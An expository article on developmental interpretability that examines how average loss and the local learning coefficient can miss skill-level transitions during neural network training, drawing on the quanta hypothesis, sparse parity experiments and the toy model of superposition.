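# What whole-model training metrics miss when neural networks learn many skills at once

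## Loss curves, learning coefficients and what counts as a transition

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, over many small steps to reduce its errors. Researchers track this process with metrics computed at intervals. Many of these are whole-model metrics, which summarize the entire network in one number taken over its whole training distribution. Average loss is the familiar example, and the local learning coefficient is a newer one from a branch of Bayesian statistics. But a large language model learns grammar, arithmetic, code syntax and many other skills in the same run, and a single number may change only slightly, or not at all, when one of these skills changes. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside networks during training, and its main aim, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),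 is to explain development rather than to forecast it. Anyone who wants to use the same metrics to warn of new capabilities needs to know how many changes they miss.

### Loss, checkpoints and components

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss that appears on a training curve is an average of these values. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, write it for $n$ texts of $K$ tokens each, in a form equivalent to

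$$\ell_n(w)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_w\!\left(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\right),$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights together and $t^i_k$ for the $k$-th token of text $i$.

Because the loss curve averages over all tokens, it can hide a sudden change in one skill. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and within a few steps the probability the network gives the right answer on those tokens rises from 10% to 74%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002. The curve can also merge two skills learned over the same stretch of training into a single dip, and it may not move at all if the network gets better at one thing while getting worse at another.

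Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at chosen steps of training. Most later analysis uses these checkpoints, so their spacing limits how precisely researchers can date a change, whichever metric they use.

The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and the MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Each head and each MLP has its own weights and counts as a component. One component can change while the others stay much the same.

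### Behaviour, structure and the posterior

A transition is a relatively fast change during training in what a network computes or can do. Researchers often call it a "phase transition", a term from physics, and they use the term for quite different kinds of events.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) separates behavioural transitions from structural ones. In a behavioural transition, the network's outputs change, and it begins to answer correctly a kind of question it used to get wrong. In a structural transition, the network's internal mechanism changes. A standard example is the appearance of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again.

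A network's behaviour and internal structure can change at different times. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a hidden mechanism that becomes usable only after a delay. Training loss is already low by then, so it can't fall much further.

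"Transition" also has a Bayesian meaning. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights, rather than updating a single setting step by step. This distribution, the posterior, shifts as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, shows that the posterior can jump from one region of weight space to another at a critical value of $n$. This kind of transition has an exact mathematical definition, unlike the behavioural and structural kinds.

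A phase transition in the posterior need not correspond to anything in an actual training run. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network that must represent six features in two dimensions, and whose solutions look like regular polygons. They calculated that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon near $n = 600$, and sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700. Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) never produced that switch in their experiments, perhaps because the two regions lie too far apart or a ridge of high loss separates them. Chen and colleagues state that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition, though they conjecture that the transitions SGD does make have underlying posterior transitions.

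Changes called transitions also differ in how sudden they are. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses a single attention head that learns to copy, again with the amount of data as the variable. With softmax attention, the usual kind, copying sets in discontinuously, without a precursor signal. With a simplified linear attention, fluctuations grow before an initial transition, and copying then develops gradually.

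### The local learning coefficient

Average loss records how well a network predicts. The local learning coefficient (LLC), usually written $\lambda$, records how tightly the loss constrains the weights near their current values. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by a volume. Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss, that is, a point with no lower point close by. Collect all nearby weights whose loss lies within a small tolerance $e$ of the minimum, and let $V(e)$ be the volume they fill. As $e$ shrinks, so does the volume, and to leading order

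$$V(e)\propto e^{\lambda}.$$

(In some cases a power of $\log(1/e)$ multiplies the right-hand side, but the exponent $\lambda$ stays the same.) A low $\lambda$ means that the weights can still vary a lot even at a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also describe $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

If each of a model's $d$ weights matters independently, the loss near the minimum looks like $w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2$. The weight settings within tolerance $e$ form a ball of radius $\sqrt{e}$, whose volume is proportional to $e^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. Statisticians call such models regular. Steeper or shallower curvature changes the constant factor in the volume but not $\lambda$.

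Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and excess loss $K(u,v)=(u+v)^2$. Changing either weight alone from a minimum raises the loss, but the loss depends only on their sum. The points within tolerance $e$ form a strip along the line $u=-v$, with a width proportional to $\sqrt{e}$ and a length that does not shrink as $e$ falls. The area is therefore proportional to $e^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$, whereas a regular model with two weights has $\lambda=1$. If the tolerance drops by a factor of 100, the strip's area shrinks by a factor of 10 and the area of the regular model's disc shrinks by a factor of 100. Changing variables to $s=u+v$ and $t=u-v$ gives the same $\lambda$, because the loss becomes $s^2$, which does not depend on $t$, and Lau and colleagues prove that smooth invertible changes of variables preserve $\lambda$.

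Directions can also be partly free. A weight that enters the loss as a fourth power contributes $1/4$ to the learning coefficient instead of $1/2$. Real networks have many free and partly free directions, so the raw parameter count is a poor measure of their complexity.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues perturb the weights around $w^*$ and see how far the loss rises on average:

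$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\,\big].$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over weights drawn with probability proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\}$. The regular model gives a check. When $\gamma$ is negligible, each of the $d$ squared weights raises the loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average, for a total of $d/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $d/2$.

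To draw the samples, researchers normally use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It resembles ordinary training with noise added and a spring attached to the starting point:

$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\big[\,n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\,\big]+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\epsilon,$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch of $m$ examples. The last column of the table gives the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters.

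| Setting | What it controls | Too low | Too high | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $\epsilon$ | Length of each move and amount of noise | Sampler never settles; estimate too low | Numerical instability; estimate too high or infinite | 0.001 |
| Localization $\gamma$ | Pull back towards $w^*$ | Chain escapes to a better solution; estimate can turn negative | Spring drowns out the loss | 100 |
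| Inverse temperature, as $n\beta$ | Weight of the loss relative to noise | Samples stray into other basins | Little movement; noisier estimate | 21.7 |
| Steps per chain | Time to explore | Estimate too low | Wasted computing time | 200 |
| Number of chains | Independent repeats to average | Noisy estimate | Wasted computing time | 20 |
| Batch size $m$ | Examples per gradient | Noisy gradients | Higher cost per step | 100 |

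Users can also discard the early part of each chain, the burn-in, because the loss is still rising there and including it lowers the estimate. The choice of $\gamma$ is a compromise, since the samples should cover the minimum in question but not its neighbours (*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, 2025). *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and proposes a different volume measure that doesn't use it.

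One weakness of the estimator is that the learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum, and a network in mid-training is not at one. The sampler may therefore find lower loss than it started with, which makes the estimate negative, although the true $\lambda$ cannot be. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report stable estimates throughout training when $\gamma$, which sets the pull toward the starting weights, is strong enough. They leave the explanation as an open problem, suggesting that the procedure may return the coefficient of some other function that does have a critical point at the current weights. Stable estimates are not necessarily accurate, however, because a strong pull can itself make them stable. In the largest tests that Lau and colleagues ran, with a million samples, the loss term had a multiplier of about 72,000 against a $\gamma$ of 1. In the language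 model, the multiplier is 21.7 against a $\gamma$ of 100. The two losses have different scales, so the ratios are not exactly comparable, but the transformer estimates seem to depend much more on the pull.

The other weakness is that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. Lau and colleagues could check their estimator against exact values only in deep linear networks, which stack matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It performed well on those networks at sizes up to 100 million parameters, and also at weights found by SGD. For the image network ResNet18, they had no true value to compare with. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that no theorem guarantees that the kind of sampler the estimator uses converges in these settings, and treats the good local accuracy of such samplers as an empirical finding that needs explaining.

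LLC estimates depend heavily on the settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the LLC of the same trained model with different values of $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network with settings tuned for it, and 157 ± 57 for the same weights with settings carried over from another network. It also reports a negative estimate for a single dead unit. The level of an LLC estimate for a transformer is therefore not very informative by itself. The shape of the curve can be informative if the settings stay fixed from checkpoint to checkpoint, but Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier on.

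### Why theory expects stages

Watanabe's free energy formula connects loss and LLC. The free energy $F_n$ of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of the Bayesian weight the region receives after $n$ examples, so the posterior concentrates where $F_n$ is lowest. For a region around a minimum $w^*$,

$$F_n\approx n\,L_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

In the free energy, loss is multiplied by $n$ and the LLC only by $\log n$. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher. At $n=1{,}000$, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 but the higher LLC adds 34.5, so the posterior concentrates on the simple solution. At $n=10{,}000$, the reduction is 100 and the addition is 46, so the posterior concentrates on the complex one. The switch is abrupt because the ratio of the two solutions' posterior probabilities depends exponentially on the difference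 in free energy. With several solutions of falling loss and rising LLC, the posterior stays on one over a range of $n$, then jumps to the next. The switch from pentagon to hexagon in Chen and colleagues' network fits this pattern, with the loss falling from 0.069 to 0.048 and $\lambda$ rising from 7 to 8.5.

Applying the formula to training curves is an analogy, because the formula is in terms of the number of examples rather than training steps. Cullen and colleagues deliberately keep the two separate. In their account, the LLC ranks the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favour, while the dynamics of SGD determine when, or whether, a network moves between them. Hoogland and colleagues also say that the general connection remains to be understood, but they use it as a reason to look for stages at plateaus of the LLC curve.

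Transitions can also lower the LLC. When two solutions fit the training data about equally well, the formula favours the one with the smaller $\lambda$, and Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as such a move, from memorizing to generalizing. Transitions that raise the LLC can overlap in time with transitions that lower it, which makes a whole-model curve harder to interpret. For example, a network with two components of one weight each and a loss of $a^2+b^4$ has an LLC of $1/2+1/4=3/4$. If the loss becomes $a^4+b^2$, the first component's contribution falls to $1/4$ and the second's rises to $1/2$, so the LLC is still $3/4$. A refined LLC, which researchers compute for one component or one dataset at a time, would show both changes.

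Even without such cancellation, a change has to exceed the noise in the LLC estimates to be visible. For a small transformer trained on regression problems, Hoogland and colleagues found that repeated estimates with different random seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2. They add that some developmental changes may be too small to appear in the LLC curve. Before the transformer experiments, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) wrote in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that they expected transitions in larger models to be common but "hidden".

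To measure how often a whole-model metric misses transitions, we can count how many leave a separate mark on it. Suppose that researchers have established $N$ transitions in a run by some means other than the metric under test. A transition leaves a separate mark if the metric changes by more than its noise at the time of the transition, and if an observer can tell that change from the marks of other transitions. If $k$ of the $N$ transitions leave separate marks, the miss rate, or the share of real transitions that the metric fails to flag, is $(N-k)/N$.

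## The loss curve when the number of skills is known

Calculating a miss rate requires a count of the real transitions, which nobody has for an ordinary language model. Some researchers have therefore built tasks from a fixed number of separate skills, so they can plot the loss on each skill beside the loss of the whole network. The idea goes back to *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tries to explain why average loss falls smoothly as language models grow, even though particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues propose that a network's knowledge consists of quanta, indivisible skills or facts that it either has or lacks. In their model, the network learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies at which quanta help with prediction follow a power law. A smooth loss curve would then be the sum of many small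 drops.

### Five hundred subtasks in one network

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position selects the subtask. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask uses its own fixed set of three of these random bits, and the correct answer is whether the three contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The network must learn from examples which three bits each subtask uses. Subtask $i$ appears with probability proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, so the most common subtask accounts for about 35% of the examples and the rarest for about 0.006%, or roughly one example in each training batch of 20,000.

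"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports the loss on each subtask separately for small networks with one hidden layer. The loss on a subtask stays flat for a while, drops steeply and then flattens out again. These drops come at different times, and the mean loss over all subtasks declines smoothly. The network generally learns common subtasks earlier, and the number of training steps a subtask needs grows roughly as $p^{-0.81}$, where $p$ is its frequency. The second most common subtask therefore takes 2.2 times as long to learn as the most common one, but the 101st takes only about 1% longer than the 100th.

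Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, ran a similar test with 64 parity tasks of two bits each and measured how much averaging smooths the curve. The transition in the weighted mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task.

Parity suits the quanta hypothesis unusually well, though. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still does no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Partial progress therefore doesn't lower the loss. It may well do so in grammar or arithmetic, and Minniti and colleagues say it is unclear how far their picture extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

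Designing the tasks doesn't always determine which skills a network learns, or how many. Minniti and colleagues also built tasks in which one function, the parent, is a component of another, the child. When questions about the child were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parent, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently without relying on the parents.

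### How small the steps become

The smoothness follows from the power law. Suppose quantum $k$ matters for a share $p_k$ of all tokens, with

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)},$$

where $\zeta(1+\alpha)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. If learning the quantum lowers the loss on those tokens by a gain $g$, it lowers the mean loss by only $g\,p_k$. After the first $n$ quanta, the loss still to be removed is

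$$L_n-L_\infty=g\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{g}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

which is the smooth power law that researchers observe. An individual quantum leaves a readable step only if $g\,p_k$ is at least as large as the smallest drop $\delta$ that an observer can tell from noise, which means

$$k\le\left(\frac{g}{\delta\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Suppose the exponent $1+\alpha$ is 1.5, the gain is 2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) and the smallest readable drop is 0.001 nats. Since $\zeta(1.5)\approx2.61$, quantum $k$ lowers the mean loss by about $0.77\,k^{-1.5}$ nats. Quantum 83 is the last with a readable drop. If the network learns 10,000 quanta, the drops from the other 9,917 are too small to read, a miss rate of over 99%. Together these 9,917 lower the mean loss by about 0.15 nats, 150 times the smallest readable drop. The loss curve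 therefore falls visibly while the network learns them, but readers can't attribute any part of the fall to a particular skill.

The result depends less on the inputs than one might expect. The table shows it for several sets of inputs. One row uses the exponent of 1.083 that Michaud and colleagues infer for language models from their scaling curve. The last row applies the same threshold to the 500 parity subtasks, where going from guessing to certainty lowers the loss on a subtask by one bit, or 0.69 nats.

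| Case | Exponent | Gain (nats) | Smallest readable drop (nats) | Skills with a readable step | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 83 of 10,000 | 99.2% |
| Ten times finer readings | 1.5 | 2 | 0.0001 | 388 of 10,000 | 96.1% |
| Exponent inferred for language | 1.083 | 2 | 0.001 | 107 of 10,000 | 98.9% |
| Multitask sparse parity | 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.001 | about 50 of 500 | about 90% |

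These miss rates are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that frequencies follow an exact power law, that every quantum brings the same gain, that each token depends on a single quantum, and that the noise stays constant through training. A rare skill with a very large gain per token would stand out more than its rank suggests. The calculation also treats each step as if it happened alone, so it underestimates how many steps the loss curve would miss. The threshold and the total of 10,000 are arbitrary.

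### Steps that overlap in time

Two drops in the loss that would each be visible alone look like one if they happen close enough together. Suppose each drop follows a logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{(t-t_0)/s})$, where $t_0$ is the midpoint and $s$ sets how long the drop takes. Going from 10% to 90% of the drop takes about $4.4s$. The curve's steepness over time is a single hump with the shape $\operatorname{sech}^2\!\big((t-t_0)/2s\big)$.

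The sum of two equal humps has two peaks only if it dips halfway between them, which requires each hump to be curving upward there. A hump's curvature changes sign where $\operatorname{sech}^2=2/3$, about $1.317s$ from its midpoint, so the two midpoints must lie more than $2.63s$ apart. If they are closer, the slope of the loss has one peak, however low the noise. If one drop is larger than the other, the gap must be wider still. Someone who knew the exact shape of a single drop could fit two of them to the curve, but nobody knows that shape for an unknown skill.

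This limit can be stricter than the limit on size. If the 500 parity subtasks have learning times that grow as $p^{-0.81}$, and $s$ is 5% of the time a subtask takes to learn, only about the first eight subtasks have separate peaks, compared with about 50 whose drops are large enough to read. The 5% figure is a guess, and the estimate considers each pair of neighbouring subtasks separately.

### Skills that fall like dominoes

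The estimate also assumes that a network learns its skills in parallel, each at a pace set by its frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If the network learned them in parallel, the rarer task should take about ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to improve rapidly on it only after finishing the more frequent task. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

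Liu and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain SGD moves the weights along the sum of all the skills' gradients, so a rare skill advances slowly but steadily. A variant called SignGD keeps only the sign of each coordinate of that sum and moves every weight by the same amount. While the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all the signs and the rare skill hardly advances. Once the common skill's gradient has shrunk to almost nothing, the rare skill determines the signs and advances at full speed. Liu and colleagues checked this in a simplified model that represents each skill as one direction in weight space. Under SGD, the second skill's learning time grew in inverse proportion to its frequency. Under SignGD, it levelled off at twice the first skill's learning time, and Adam, a widely used optimizer, gave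 results in between.

In the Domino model, the idealized version, every skill takes the same time to learn and each one starts when the previous one ends, so transitions never overlap and the $2.63s$ limit no longer matters. But the model also requires each skill to be far more frequent than the next, so the steps in the loss soon become tiny. If the first skill has a frequency of 90%, each later one is ten times rarer than the one before, and the gain is again 2 nats, the drops are 1.8, 0.18, 0.018, 0.0018 and 0.00018 nats. Only the first four exceed a threshold of 0.001 nats.

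With a flatter distribution the steps shrink more slowly, but the skills overlap again. A second model in the same work, the Resource model, makes it possible to calculate by how much. It tracks the part $u_i$ of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_jp_ju_j+N_0}.$$

The skills compete for a limited capacity to change, each receiving a share proportional to $p_iu_i$, while $\eta$ sets the overall speed and $N_0$ represents wasted capacity. Dividing the equation for one skill by the equation for another removes the shared denominator and gives $u_j=u_i^{\,p_j/p_i}$. If skill $j$ is ten times rarer than skill $i$, the network has learned 21% of $j$ by the time it has learned 90% of $i$. In the worked example, the network has learned 86% of the eleventh quantum by the time it has learned 90% of the tenth, so it learns the two almost simultaneously.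 Liu and colleagues likewise found clear dominoes only among the first few skills and only when frequencies fell off steeply.

Neither model fits the parity experiments exactly. For a frequency exponent of 1.4, parallel learning predicts that loss falls with the number of training steps to the power −0.29, and the Domino model predicts −0.4. Michaud and colleagues measured about −0.45. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several settings of Adam, the best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions. How much a network learns skills in parallel therefore seems to depend partly on the optimizer, and a miss rate measured under one optimizer may not hold under another.

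Skills can also interfere with one another. In Liu and colleagues' model of skills as directions, when a network has more skills than dimensions, some skills get worse, temporarily or permanently, because stronger skills pull the weights in the wrong direction for them. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes that a related effect slows the fall of loss in language models, as the gradients of individual examples come to oppose one another systematically and improvements on some examples interfere with improvements on others. Such interference is one way changes could cancel out in the average loss.

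### Tokens that depend on several skills

Natural language has no list of subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues split the loss by token instead. They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens of text for models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens into vectors and back. On some tokens, the loss falls abruptly at one model size. They call these tokens monogenic, a term borrowed from genetics, meaning that prediction depends on one quantum. On most tokens, the loss improves at several sizes, and they call these polygenic, meaning that prediction depends on many quanta.

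Minniti and colleagues deliberately built a polygenic case. They gave a network 32 tasks, each of which combines a private parity with a parity that all the tasks share, using NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. On one task they highlight, the loss first fell to a plateau near half a bit when the network had learned the private parity, then collapsed when it had also learned the shared one. The plateau is at that height because the answer is certain to be 1 when the private parity is 0, but when the private parity is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, which the network still has to guess.

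Two steps are easy to see in a loss curve. A token that draws on dozens of skills would have a nearly smooth curve, because averaging would hide the individual skills just as it does in the whole-model loss. Splitting the data into finer groups doesn't solve this problem by itself, which is one reason to also split the loss by direction in weight space.

All of this assumes that the quanta are real, and the evidence for that from Pythia is weak. Michaud and colleagues compared seven finished models of different sizes rather than following one network through training. They had a single run per size, and they note that some of the abrupt drops could be noise. They also found no sign that tokens form separate solved and unsolved clusters, as examples in the parity task would. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying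 process might be the simpler explanation.

Their attempt to list the quanta of a language model doesn't supply the missing count either. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped those whose gradients point in similar directions, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicts 1.08. But the same method gave about 1.1 for the parity network, where the true exponent is 1.4. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that quanta found this way often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent when many of them build on others.

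### Whether there is anything discrete to miss

If language models learn their skills gradually, the loss curve can hide far fewer transitions. The best-known argument for gradual learning is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which examines abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow and traces the suddenness to how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens and the score counts only exact matches. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises in steps of 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.03 to 0.08, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59, so steady improvement looks like a late surge.

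Their data fit this account. On arithmetic problems, the jump in the GPT-3 family's scores disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches. With larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One is exact match, and the other gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise.

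The argument doesn't apply to the parity experiments, because they use cross-entropy loss, which is continuous and still shows clear drops. It is a serious objection for language, where much of the early evidence for sudden abilities relied on all-or-nothing scores. But it doesn't establish that learning is gradual. A smooth curve of wrong tokens is an average over many problems, and the average over 500 parity subtasks is also smooth, even though the loss on individual subtasks drops suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that learning is gradual. They allow that some abilities may be genuinely abrupt and describe the quanta hypothesis as worth further study.

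Later work has looked for jumps in ability that still appear when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities) all began to improve once pre-training loss fell below a certain value. This supports the use of whole-model loss, since its level might indicate when an ability will appear. But researchers first have to find the threshold by testing for that ability, because it appears in the test results and not as a bend in the loss curve.

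The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies in the mix, and both transitions appeared in validation loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Because these measures are related, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Also, a reorganization that appears in all of them at once is not a small change that an average would hide.

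The most detailed evidence doesn't fully support either side. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition problems of up to 35 digits, varying only the random seed, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, networks that could handle the longer sums and networks that couldn't. The clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous error, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They saw the same pattern in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways, then trained each copy further on a mixture that contained 10% MMLU questions. Some copies learned to answer in multiple-choice format and the others scored close to zero, and the split was statistically significant in the loss as well.

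Among the small transformers, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually with size. Results from a single run at each size can therefore show a jump even when the average over many runs is smooth. This supports the view that a network tends either to have a given skill or to lack it. It is weaker evidence about how suddenly a network learns a skill during training, because Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, and a successful network could have acquired its skill slowly.

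Some skills seem to develop slowly, such as bracket matching in Pythia-1B. A slow change is not a transition, so it should not be counted when calculating a miss rate. It is no easier to find in the average loss, though, because a skill that lowers the average by 0.0001 nats lowers it by the same amount whether the network needs a hundred steps to learn it or a hundred thousand. According to the same survey, Krakauer and colleagues argue that an accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. In their view, researchers have to identify the mechanism inside the network that produces the behaviour.

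## The learning coefficient in a toy network whose transitions are known

Researchers can read a network's mechanism directly from its weights when the network is small enough to draw. The best-studied example is the toy model of superposition, the network in which Chen and colleagues found the posterior's switch from pentagon to hexagon. A group at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Researchers can tell which solution the network has reached from the polygon its weights form, without checking its loss or LLC. Chen and colleagues also trained the network in the ordinary way and estimated its LLC as it moved from one polygon to the next.

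### Six features in two dimensions

In their version, each input is a list of six numbers. Exactly one of them is nonzero, with a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with two rows and six columns and $b$ is a list of six biases, so the network has 18 parameters. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature $j$ has the value $\mu$, output $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j+b_i)$, so two features interfere when the angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees.

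Four arrows at right angles don't interfere, but they leave two features out. With five arrows, 72 degrees apart, a feature at full strength sends a false signal of 0.42 to each neighbouring output, and a bias of −0.28 removes two thirds of it. The five arrows are slightly longer than 1, which makes up for what the bias subtracts from the correct output. The pentagon has a lower loss than the four-arrow figures because a little interference adds less to the loss than ignoring a feature does.

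Near the pentagon and the hexagon, the loss either stays flat along a direction or rises quadratically, so the exact LLC, $\lambda$, is half the number of directions that aren't flat. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change its loss, so one of the 18 directions is flat and $\lambda=17/2=8.5$. The pentagon can also rotate, and it has three more flat directions because the sixth feature's arrow and bias can vary within limits without changing the loss. This gives $\lambda=14/2=7$.

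### What the LLC showed during training

Chen and colleagues trained the network from 30 random seeds, starting it close to a four-arrow figure with high loss so that it would pass through several plateaus. On each plateau the weights stayed near one figure, then moved fairly quickly to another. The first four rows of the table follow the longest sequence of transitions they list. The table also includes the hexagon for comparison, though training never reached it from the pentagon.

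| What the network represents | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (spread across chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, and a constant guess for two others | 0.153 | None | 4.1 (0.7) |
| Four features, and a constant guess for one other | 0.104 | None | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Five features (pentagon) | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Five features, and a constant guess for the sixth | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
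| Six features (hexagon) | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

Chen and colleagues plot seven runs with nine transitions in total, and the estimated LLC jumped at every one, so its miss rate for these transitions, as defined earlier, is zero. In a separate set of 400 runs with different starting points, the loss again settled on the values calculated for the known figures, and figures with lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

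Nine transitions are a small sample, however. Even if they were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. The transitions were also easy to detect, because the network moved between plateaus of the loss, so the loss curve also showed every transition, and only one thing happened at a time. Each estimate in the plots averages six readings 30 epochs (passes through the training data) apart, which would blur any two transitions within about 180 epochs of each other.

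The exact values provide limited support. All nine plotted transitions start from a four-arrow figure, where the loss isn't smooth enough to have a single LLC. For a simpler version with four features, Chen and colleagues found values of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. They could check the estimator against exact values only at the last three figures in the table, and each estimate was too high, by between 0.5 and 1.4.

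The estimates in the table also depended on manual tuning. Chen and colleagues chose a separate sampler step size for each group of figures with similar loss, from 0.0000005 to 0.00005, and discarded chains that escaped to a better solution. They couldn't tune this way during training, because they didn't know in advance which figure the network would reach. With fixed settings, some estimates turned negative, although the order of the figures remained correct. The negative estimates are tolerable in a network with 18 weights, because the order matters more than the level for monitoring. But in a large network, nobody has a catalogue of solutions to check the order against.

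The pentagon row and the two below it also show that the LLC can rise when the loss barely changes, and stay constant when the loss clearly falls. When the network adds a constant guess for the sixth feature (1/12, the feature's average value), the loss falls by 0.007, less than 8% of the drop over the whole sequence. The exact LLC rises by 1.5, as much as if the network had learned to represent the feature properly. Moving from there to the hexagon would lower the loss by about twice as much, but the exact LLC would stay at 8.5 and the estimated LLC would fall from 9.9 to 9.0.

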